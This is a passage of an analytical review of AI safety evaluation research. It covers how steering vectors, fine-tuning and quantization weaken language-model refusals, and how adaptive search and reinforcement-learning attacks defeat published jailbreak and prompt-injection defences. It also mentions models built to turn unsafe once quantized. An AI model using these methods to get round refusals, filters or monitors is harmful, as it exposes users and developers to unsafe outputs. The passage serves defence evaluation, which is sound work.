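The paper gives the ASR for CoP with compliance steering on Llama-3 as 81.25% in its main results but 93% in a separate table. The two sources are closer on direct requests to the steered model (38.5% in the main results, 36% in the table) and on CoP against the original model (71% and 73%). The table has only whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 requests, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 12 points. The gap is also larger than the 10.25 points that steering added to CoP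 in the main results. If 93% is right, Llama-3 behaves much like the other two models, and steering and search compound on all three.

A more serious concern is how Xiong and colleagues chose the strength of the compliance vector. They tried five values on Llama-3 and settled on about 1.3, looking for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate. According to the appendix, they measured that refusal rate on harmful questions from SorryBench, another refusal benchmark. A real developer would want the model to keep refusing such questions. If the description is accurate, the tuning favoured the failure that the study then measured. Llama-3, the model used for tuning, also had by far the largest rise on direct requests.

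The evidence on the JSON vector is mixed. It raised Llama-3's ASR on HarmBench by 18 points but lowered the model's refusal rate on SorryBench by only two or three, depending on the judge. The two SorryBench judges also gave very different refusal rates for the unsteered model, 25% and 86%. Some disagreement between the benchmarks is natural, since refusing less is not the same as giving harmful answers. But steering also changes the form of the model's replies, and Xiong and colleagues don't report having people check whether HarmBench's classifier is as accurate on harmful-looking JSON as on ordinary prose.

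### The proposed mechanism

Xiong and colleagues build their explanation on shallow safety alignment, the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They split the probability of a reply y to a request x into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

They call the first factor the refusal gate. Steering towards compliance makes helpful openings more likely, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from its opening. Steering towards JSON could have a similar effect by making the reply open with a JSON structure instead of an apology.

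To test this, they had another model, Mistral 7B, answer the HarmBench requests and kept 125 replies that HarmBench's classifier judged harmful. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much steering changed Llama-3's and Gemma's predictions at each token of these replies. With both vectors, the predictions changed most over the first few tokens, and the difference then shrank quickly. The early difference was largest on the harmful replies.

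The result fits the explanation, but it would probably look similar if the explanation were wrong. The compliance vector comes from the contrast between refusal and helpful openings, so we would expect it to change openings. The later predictions may agree simply because both versions of the model were given the same harmful reply, and even an unsteered model tends to continue such a reply once it is under way. A more direct test would be to steer only the first few tokens in one run and only the later tokens in another, and see which raises the ASR.

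The second part of the explanation is how the models represent requests. Xiong and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, with high accuracy across the layers of Llama-3. The classifier computes a score w · h, where w is a list of weights, and compares it with a threshold. Steering changes the score by α(w · v). If that change is large enough and in the right direction, a harmful request's score moves to the harmless side of the threshold, and whatever normally triggers a refusal may no longer do so.

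Their evidence for such a shift is a plot made with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. They drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests at layer 30. With compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, and with JSON steering, 58.2% did.

Those percentages mean little because t-SNE distorts distances and directions, so a straight line on the plot doesn't correspond to any particular boundary in the model's activations. The position of each point also depends on which other points are plotted, so adding the steered requests could change the layout. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the plot is qualitative and the line only illustrative. The percentages also don't match the models' behaviour, because they are almost equal while compliance steering raised Llama-3's direct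 ASR to 38.5% and JSON steering raised it to only 20%. Applying the linear classifier directly to the steered activations would have avoided the problems with t-SNE and let Xiong and colleagues check whether the requests that crossed the boundary were the ones the model answered.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) offer firmer evidence of such a shift. They audited steering on six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They applied vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, each at several strengths and in both directions.

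Li and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model comply and adding it makes the model refuse. They then measured the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for vectors pointing in opposite ways.

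Vectors generally raised the ASR when they pointed away from refusal and lowered it when they pointed towards refusal. Under one jailbreak template, the similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in ASR between vectors on five of the six models, and almost none on the smallest. Judging by the reported p-values, each regression used only about nine vectors, but a relationship this strong on five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

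The causal test was less impressive. Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction:

v⊥ = v − (v · r)r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If that part were responsible for the whole effect, the ASR should have returned to its original level. On the five larger models, the average change in ASR shrank by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B under the same template, it went from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions and not just one, or that later layers of the model rebuild the part they removed. Either would make the similarity a good predictor of danger and a poor guide to repair.

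### Fixed templates show amplification without search

Li and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench directly and inside two fixed jailbreak templates. Steering typically moved the ASR by less than 15 points with direct requests, but some traits raised it by more than 30 points with the templates. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

Averaged over all traits and strengths, the effects are smaller, but on the larger models steering still changed the ASR more with the templates than with direct requests. On Qwen 32B, the average change was 2.2 points with direct requests and 12.7 and 17.9 points with the two templates. On Llama-2, it was 1.5, 2.8 and 4.9 points, respectively. On Qwen 3B, the templates made no difference or reduced the effect.

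There was no search here, so repeated attempts can't explain the larger effect. The effect may be larger because the template already worked some of the time before steering. As with stronger attacker models, the same shift in log-odds adds more percentage points to a moderate ASR than to one near zero.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) describes another reason, based on tests of steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that look harmful. The steered models still refused plain harmful requests but were less robust when jailbreak text preceded the request. Activations for these disguised requests were much closer to those for harmless requests, so a vector that increased compliance with harmless requests also increased compliance with disguised harmful ones. This is the closest independent support for the idea that evaluating only on benchmarks can miss the damage.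 It also suggests that search could help an attacker by more than adding attempts, because each rewrite by an attacker model may move the request's activations into the region where steering has the most effect.

In the audit, however, steering didn't always weaken a model. A vector for a trait that Li and colleagues call coordinating with other AIs lowered the ASR, and so did one for opposition to LGBTQ rights, though the latter vector also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The name of a trait was a poor guide to its effect, so a developer has to test each vector.

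### Random directions as a missing control

If a vector for JSON replies weakens refusals, the cause might be something specific to JSON, or any sufficiently strong steering might disturb the model. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues (2025) steered several model families in random directions, which raised the probability of complying with a harmful request from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Vectors for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into interpretable features), had a comparable effect.

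On Llama-2 and Gemma, the JSON vector raised the direct ASR by about 12 points, near the top of the range that random directions produced. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks, models and steering strengths differ. Xiong and colleagues report no test with a random vector of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of the rise is specific to JSON. The larger rises from compliance steering are harder to attribute to a random disturbance.

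Other formatting vectors seem to weaken refusals much less than the JSON vector does. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) compares harmless-looking vectors built from tampered data with clean ones. For a vector that made a Llama model write in lowercase, tampering raised the ASR by 51 points. Since no tampered vector exceeded 55%, the clean version can't have had an ASR much above 4%.

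Random vectors would be a useful baseline for developers, as plain repetition is for an attack. If a JSON steering vector weakens refusals no more than random vectors of equal strength do, choosing different training examples is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to reduce the strength or steer fewer layers.

### Repairing the vector

Xiong and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to keep the benefit of compliance steering without the loss of safety. Their method, STEER-BIND, uses 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals, so the vector should encourage each kind of reply where it belongs. They tested it on Llama-3, and these are the figures from the separate table mentioned earlier:

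| Llama-3-8B | Refusals of harmless prompts | ASR, direct requests | ASR, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance steering | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| STEER-BIND | 1% | 5% | 76% |

STEER-BIND removed nearly all of the loss, both for direct requests and under search, but it may have done so by barely changing the model. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 2% to 1%, a difference of one prompt if the test used the same 100 as before, and the other two figures are also close to the original model's. A vector with no effect could have produced nearly the same figures. Gemma would have been a far better test because it refused 18% of harmless prompts before steering, so a successful repair would have had to lower that figure substantially while keeping the ASR down.

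Adding the same vector v to every activation shifts the score w · h by the same amount for harmful and harmless requests, at least at the layer where the developer adds it. Any difference in the vector's effect on the two kinds of request has to come from later layers. A developer could instead apply the vector only when a classifier labels the request harmless. Xiong and colleagues based their compliance vector on conditional activation steering, a method designed for this kind of selective use, but they applied the vector to every request. Conditional use would move the problem to the classifier, which an attacker could then try to fool.

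*OPIUM* (2026) takes the finding as established and adjusts a vector after the developer has made it, so that the model's activations on harmless tasks stay close to those of the unsteered model. The aim is to reduce both the loss of safety and unnecessary refusals.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch. Developers would test the model with and without the vector, include automated attacks, and repeat the tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. Their results support testing with jailbreak search as well as direct requests. After steering, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to three of 50 direct requests, but to 42 of the 50 when attacked with CoP.

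## Fine-tuned and quantized models under direct requests and under search

Few developers steer activations, but many fine-tune a released model on their own data or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Both change the model's weights and can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data clearly makes some models comply more often with direct harmful requests. There is less evidence about their robustness to search, because studies tend to test only one of the two. Severe compression makes models much easier to jailbreak, while moderate compression has no consistent effect.

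### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past conversations with customers, and adjusts the weights to make the reply in each example more probable. A developer can adjust every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The model then uses W₀ + AB as its weights.

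Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024, first circulated in 2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. They trained two models for one pass through public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests at temperature zero. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

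| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of reply to 53 requests, up from 1. The starting rates differ between datasets because each has its own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but each comparison uses the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of refusal robustness worse. More passes through the data did not always do so, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

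Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Shallow safety alignment is a more specific explanation. Harmless datasets consist almost entirely of helpful replies, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin its replies helpfully.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's resistance to jailbreaks more when the data resembled that used in the model's original safety training. Even training a model to refuse can make it more likely to comply. Direct Preference Optimization, a common training method, uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues, who found that both probabilities can fall while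 the gap between them grows. The lost probability then goes to other replies, sometimes ones with the opposite meaning, such as compliance instead of refusal.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, after one pass of LoRA training on Dolly. The average harmfulness of replies to direct requests rose substantially in all three, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. These averages reflect both how often the models complied and how harmful their replies were, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

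### Fine-tuned models under search

To see how such models fare under search, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, ran TAP on popular open models and on models that other developers had derived from them. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as both the attacker model and the judge. The main text gives no query budget. These are some of the results:

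| Original model | ASR, TAP | Derived model | ASR, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | Hermes 3 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | LongWriter | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | Hermes 2 Pro | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | SQLCoder | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48% | CodeLlama | 60% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 100% | Dolphin | 100% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models much easier to jailbreak, but many of the pairs they compare don't show the same model before and after fine-tuning. According to the paper, CodeLlama was built from the base version of Llama 2, which never had the chat version's safety training, so fine-tuning could not have removed it. Several other developers also appear to have started from base models. The developer of the Dolphin models deliberately removed refusals from the training examples, so those models don't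 test the effect of harmless data. Mistral's jailbreak rate was already 100%, so it could not rise.

SQLCoder, a version of Llama 3 trained to write database queries, probably comes closest to a clean test of fine-tuning. TAP succeeded on three more requests with SQLCoder than with the original, a rise of 6 percentage points. The 95% interval is about −13 to 25 points if the two runs are treated as independent. SQLCoder may have lost little robustness because its training data was narrow, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

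Kumar and colleagues report no results for direct requests, so half of the four-way comparison is missing. The TAP results alone cannot show whether Hermes 3 would also answer harmful requests made directly, in which case the search would have added little.

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct themselves, using LoRA on six datasets. They attacked every version with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, three searches that use the target's weights. They used HarmBench's default attack settings and its classifier as the judge. All the success rates are multiples of 1/80, which suggests they used 80 requests.

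| Training data | ASR, GCG | ASR, AutoPrompt | ASR, PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Alpaca | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful answers (Circuit Breakers data) | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% |

The largest rise from fine-tuning on harmless data was four requests out of 80, although Pandey and colleagues describe the legal and cybersecurity models as more vulnerable. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of −6 to 16 percentage points for that rise, so the results are compatible with a small loss of robustness or none. Training stopped once the model's prediction error fell to a set level, which left little time for damage. Under the same rule, however, harmful data raised the rates by 37 to 49 points.

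The attacks were also weak. GCG's 13.8% on the original model is barely above the 12% that Beyer and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 8B with a single plain request, and well below the 32% they got with GCG. Pandey and colleagues also sent direct requests, but they show those results only in a chart. Their study therefore covers all four conditions in some form, but it includes no black-box search and found no clear loss of refusal robustness from harmless data for a search to magnify.

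Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured a clear loss of refusal robustness after harmless fine-tuning, but they did not run a search on those models. This evidence therefore does not show whether search magnifies the loss.

### Quantization

A model's weights are normally stored as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits instead of 16. In the simple version that Kumar and colleagues describe, the software divides each weight w by the largest absolute weight in its group, m, multiplies by a constant S and rounds to a whole number:

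q = round(S × w / m).

When the model runs, the software recovers an approximate weight, q × m / S. One bit stores the sign, so S is 127 at 8 bits, 7 at 4 bits and 1 at 2 bits. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.201 at 8 bits, 0.214 at 4 bits and 0 at 2 bits. Practical formats reduce these errors by rounding weights in small groups, but 2-bit storage still loses far more information than 8-bit storage.

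Unlike fine-tuning on helpful replies, rounding does not push the model towards any particular behaviour. It could make a borderline refusal more or less likely. Kumar and colleagues ran the same TAP attack on three quantized Llama models:

| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
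| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

At 2 bits, the ASR rose by 22 to 42 points on all three models, which is hard to attribute to chance. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that moderate quantization may improve robustness, but Llama 2 doesn't fit that pattern. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the weights, so luck in the search or a difference in how the two versions ran seems a more likely explanation for the 26-point drop in Llama 3.1's ASR. The paper describes three runs for each model, but the table may not show an average, because every rate is a multiple of 2%, as it would be for a single run of 50 requests.

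*MixAT* (2025) provides a more complete test, applying both direct requests and search to the same models before and after 4-bit quantization. It used three versions of Zephyr 7B, an open model with weak refusals: the original, one trained with CAT, and one trained with MixAT. CAT is a form of adversarial training that teaches the model to refuse while the trainer makes small changes to the numbers representing the request. MixAT combines those changes with paraphrased requests. The test used 40 HarmBench requests, and a language model judged the responses.

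| Model | Weights | Direct requests | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Unquantized | 77.5% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Zephyr | 4-bit | 85% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Zephyr with CAT | Unquantized | 0% | 52.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Zephyr with CAT | 4-bit | 0% | 55% | 65% | 12.5% |
| Zephyr with MixAT | Unquantized | 0% | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Zephyr with MixAT | 4-bit | 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 5% |

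The paper concludes that quantization slightly improves robustness while lowering capability, with scores on the MMLU knowledge test falling by about two points. Most of the success rates under search fell or stayed the same, but a single request changes a rate by 2.5 points, and results vary a great deal between runs of the same search. In a separate check on one unchanged CAT model, three runs of PAIR gave ASRs of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%, and three runs of TAP gave 42.5%, 27.5% and 47.5%. PAIR's fall from 75% to 65% after quantization could therefore easily be noise.

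The standard deviation across those runs was about 10 points for TAP and 19 for PAIR. At that level, a tester would need roughly 17 runs of TAP, or 57 of PAIR, on each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but one search before a change and one after it may be too few. The variation was much smaller on the original Zephyr and the MixAT model, whose ASRs were close to 100% and 0% respectively.

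Run-to-run variation also makes the apparent improvements in Kumar's table less convincing. If TAP varied as much there, the difference between two runs on the same model would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. A 26-point gap would then be unusual but not extraordinary, especially since it is the largest gap in six comparisons at 4 and 8 bits.

The Zephyr results include all four success rates, but they can't show whether search magnifies a loss from quantization, because there was no clear loss. The direct rate stayed at zero on both trained models after quantization. On the original Zephyr, three more direct requests succeeded, but the searches had already succeeded on nearly every request before quantization.

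Developers often fine-tune a model and then quantize it, and the combination could be worse than either change alone. *AQUA-LLM* (2025), a study of models that answer cybersecurity questions, notes that researchers have mostly examined the two separately. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests the combination by fine-tuning models on ten examples that give them a new, obedient identity and measuring the ASR after quantization, but a developer acting in good faith would not use such examples. Egashira and colleagues, cited in both *AQUA-LLM* and *MixAT*, showed that an attacker can also build a model that behaves safely until a user quantizes it. For that reason, *MixAT* recommends checking the quantized version before releasing a model.

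### Preserving refusals

Adding refusal examples to the training data is the simplest way to protect a model during fine-tuning. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. The best result removed a little under half of the increase caused by fine-tuning on Alpaca.

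*Safe LoRA* (2024) proposes correcting the weights instead. The method compares the safety-trained model with its base version to find the directions in which safety training moved the weights, then projects parts of the LoRA update onto those directions.

Another approach is to remove, or prune, weights involved in producing harmful replies before anyone fine-tunes the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.04 after training on Dolly, compared with 0.30 for the unpruned model. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5 14B (0.08 compared with 0.20) and smaller still for Qwen2.5 32B (0.15 compared with 0.22).

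The results for safety examples and pruning come only from direct requests, so a repaired model could still be vulnerable to reworded requests, as the Zephyr model with CAT was.

A developer can also filter a weakened model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Kumar and colleagues at the security company Enkrypt AI put the company's own guardrails around all 26 models in their study. The filters stopped about 67% of the harmful queries before they reached the model and caught the rest in the replies, which reduced TAP's success rate to 0% for every model, including the 2-bit ones. The main text doesn't report how many harmless queries the filters blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would also have reduced the success rate to 0%.

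## Published defences tested again with adaptive attacks

Papers that propose defences often report attack success rates near 0%, as Kumar and colleagues did for their filters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had near-zero rates in their original papers, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

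Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how researchers test defences than about jailbreak defences.

### The defences and the attacks

Three of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a safety prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check. MELON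 runs the agent a second time without the user's task and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of injected instructions.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and checked the successes by hand. One attack followed gradients, as GCG does. Another used reinforcement learning to keep training the attacker model during the attack, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. A third used evolutionary search, with a language model rewriting the most promising prompts and up to 800 queries per case. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

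On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack reached an ASR of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It used the target's token probabilities, so it was not a black-box attack. The paper gives no results for the same attack on the undefended models, so we can't tell how much protection the defences added. Circuit Breakers did better in the weaker tests described earlier, where the ASR was 13% after 1,000 plain repetitions and 52% under CoP. Those tests used different requests, but the defence looks worse as the attacker gets more information.

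Circuit Breakers had already failed one retest. Its developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) of 9.6% and 15.7% on two models for an attack that directly adjusts the numbers representing the prompt. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised these to 51.7% and 57.2% by improving the optimisation, and to 100% on both models by also judging 20 replies per request. Much of the reported robustness therefore came from checking too few replies. Schwinn and Geisler consider this kind of attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models. It also succeeded every time on three models without the defence.

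Among the prompt-injection defences, MetaSecAlign had a reported ASR of 2% on stored attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

### The same attack without the defence

For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on undefended models. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, and compared the search with a single stored attack template. These are the results for two models that are now about a year old:

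| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored template | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
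| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The stored template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used it to test any of these defences on that model would have measured an ASR of 0% and might have credited the defence. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both blocked the template every time, but the search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and 89% against MELON.

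Some of the defences helped. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by 29 percentage points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini. Among successful searches on Gemini, the median number of queries was 46 with PIGuard and 13 without it. However, Gemini completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The difference could be partly due to chance, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per case and note that its results vary widely between runs.

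### Why stored prompts give such low rates

Stored prompts are attacks that people collected because they worked on earlier models, and developers often use the same or similar collections to build their defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that the attacks in a static benchmark are chosen before the defence exists, and that training on examples leaves a model brittle when the examples cover too few strategies.

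The Best-of-N results showed that even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts can do much better by trying many prompts. An attacker can also learn from each reply, which shows whether a prompt got past the defence. When Nasr and colleagues tested the filters, the search also had access to each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker model did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved quickly. On Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker model had information about how the defence worked.

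*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) measures how much attacks gain from being selected with the defence taken into account. On Gemma 3, the risk remaining after the defence acted was 0.87 when the selection took the defence into account and 0.57 when it did not. On Gemma 4, the figures were 0.64 and 0.48. On Qwen 3.8, the risk was about 0.04 either way.

Nasr and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of repetition, because the stored template gets one attempt per case while the search gets up to 800.

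An adaptive test can also be too weak. JBShield is a defence that monitors a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against a version of GCG modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better version of the same attack, which also used the model's weights, and reached an average ASR of 46.2%.

Researchers studying adversarial images, pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, met this problem about a decade earlier. Many defences published at leading conferences failed against simple variants of known attacks. The field eventually developed automated attacks that need little compute and reliably expose weak defences, but Nasr and colleagues argue that no equally reliable test exists yet for language models.

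### Stopping attempts and protecting requests

A defence can stop almost every attempt and still leave many requests unprotected. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore gives separate formulas for the success rate averaged over all attempts and for ASR@N. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the SAGE defence stopped 99.8% of single attempts on Gemma 2 9B but failed at least once on 12 of 100 requests when each was tried 100 times. A filter that stopped 95.6% of single attempts failed on 10.

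Each defence faced 10,000 attempts, of which about 23 succeeded against SAGE and about 444 against the filter. Dividing successes by the average number per broken request gives the number of broken requests, which is 23 divided by about 2 for SAGE and 444 divided by about 44 for the filter. Only the first success on a request adds to the ASR@100, so nearly all of the successes against the filter did not raise it.

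After 100 attempts per request, the attacker had broken 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the filter, a difference too small to show which defence is better. With only 10 attempts per request, the attacker would have broken about 2 against SAGE and nearly all 10 against the filter, if the successes were spread evenly over the broken requests.

An attempt counts as stopped here if it produces no harmful reply, whether the defence blocked it or the model refused. SAGE asks the target model to assess the request and answer it in a single reply, and blocks nothing itself, so each attempt randomly samples the safety decision again. When Zhang and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero, the number of requests lost fell from 12 to none for SAGE and from ten to nine for the filter.

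The filter always returns the same result for the same prompt, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. The filter is weaker against an attacker who varies the prompt. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, varying the prompts raised the filter's losses from 13 requests to 57.

In the human competition, the gap between the success rate of individual submissions and the final outcome is even larger. The share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON rounds to 0.0%, but Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge.

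### Defences that held up better

Some developers now include adaptive attacks in their own tests. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that has a language model summarise each request in a structured form and then rebuild the request from the summary. The defence blocks the request if important details are missing from the rebuilt version, which can be a sign of disguise, or if a separate check finds harmful intent in the original. On stored attacks, DoubtProbe lowered the average ASR on Qwen2.5 72B from 23.7% to 3.3%, and the system refused about 2% of harmless requests.

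Yin and colleagues then ran three search algorithms against the defended model on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The ASR was 4% for LLM-Fuzzer with up to 1,000 queries, 10% for PAIR with up to 100 attempts, and 22% for AutoDAN-GA, which improved a population of eight prompts over up to 100 rounds. These rates are far below those in the twelve-defence study, but Yin and colleagues used existing attacks without redesigning them for DoubtProbe. PAIR's attacker model was Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model. Yin and colleagues also give no results for the same searches without the defence, so some of the low rates may reflect weak attacks.

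The 3.3% average also includes a set of stored role-play prompts that succeeded 24.9% of the time, more often than any of the three searches. The role-play prompts and the searches were tested on different requests, but the result still makes it doubtful that the searches were the harder test. PAIR's 10% also depends on the scoring threshold. Yin and colleagues counted a score of 9 out of 10 as a success because, on inspection, such replies already contained harmful content. No reply scored 10, so PAIR's usual threshold of 10 would have given 0%.

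Derya and Sunar tested their own replacement for JBShield with attacks designed specifically for it, which used full knowledge of the defence and the model. The best attack reached an ASR of 7% and needed 13 times as much computation. This is stronger evidence than a test with standard attacks, but JBShield's developers had also tested their own defence adaptively and missed the weakness that other researchers found.

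### Does a large budget overstate the risk?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and do not measure how hard each defence is to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object to this omission in *Risk Under Pressure*. Real attackers have limited budgets and will presumably choose attacks that are worth the expense, so a defence could protect users by making attacks expensive, even if it doesn't make them fail. Attack success rate can miss this benefit, because with a budget of ten attempts it is 100% both for a model that complies on the first attempt and for one that complies on the tenth.

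One paper proposes measuring the computation an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. In one of its tests, additional safety training for Qwen3 4B raised this from 31 to 45 trillion operations per request under PAIR, and lowered the ASR after ten attempts from 98% to 75%. But under GCG, the same training raised the ASR from 36% to 67%. The computation needed to break a model therefore depends on the attack, and a sensible attacker would look for the attack that needs the least.

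The measure includes the computation used to run the target model, so a larger model appears more robust even if an attacker needs the same number of attempts. It also leaves out the chance that a commercial service will suspend an account after repeated attempts. However, a search that takes a lot of computation may need to succeed only once if other people can reuse the prompt it finds.

The objection is fair for ordinary users, most of whom will never run an optimisation program, and Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the searches in their study often needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, and a patient person could type that many by hand.

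### What a failed search establishes

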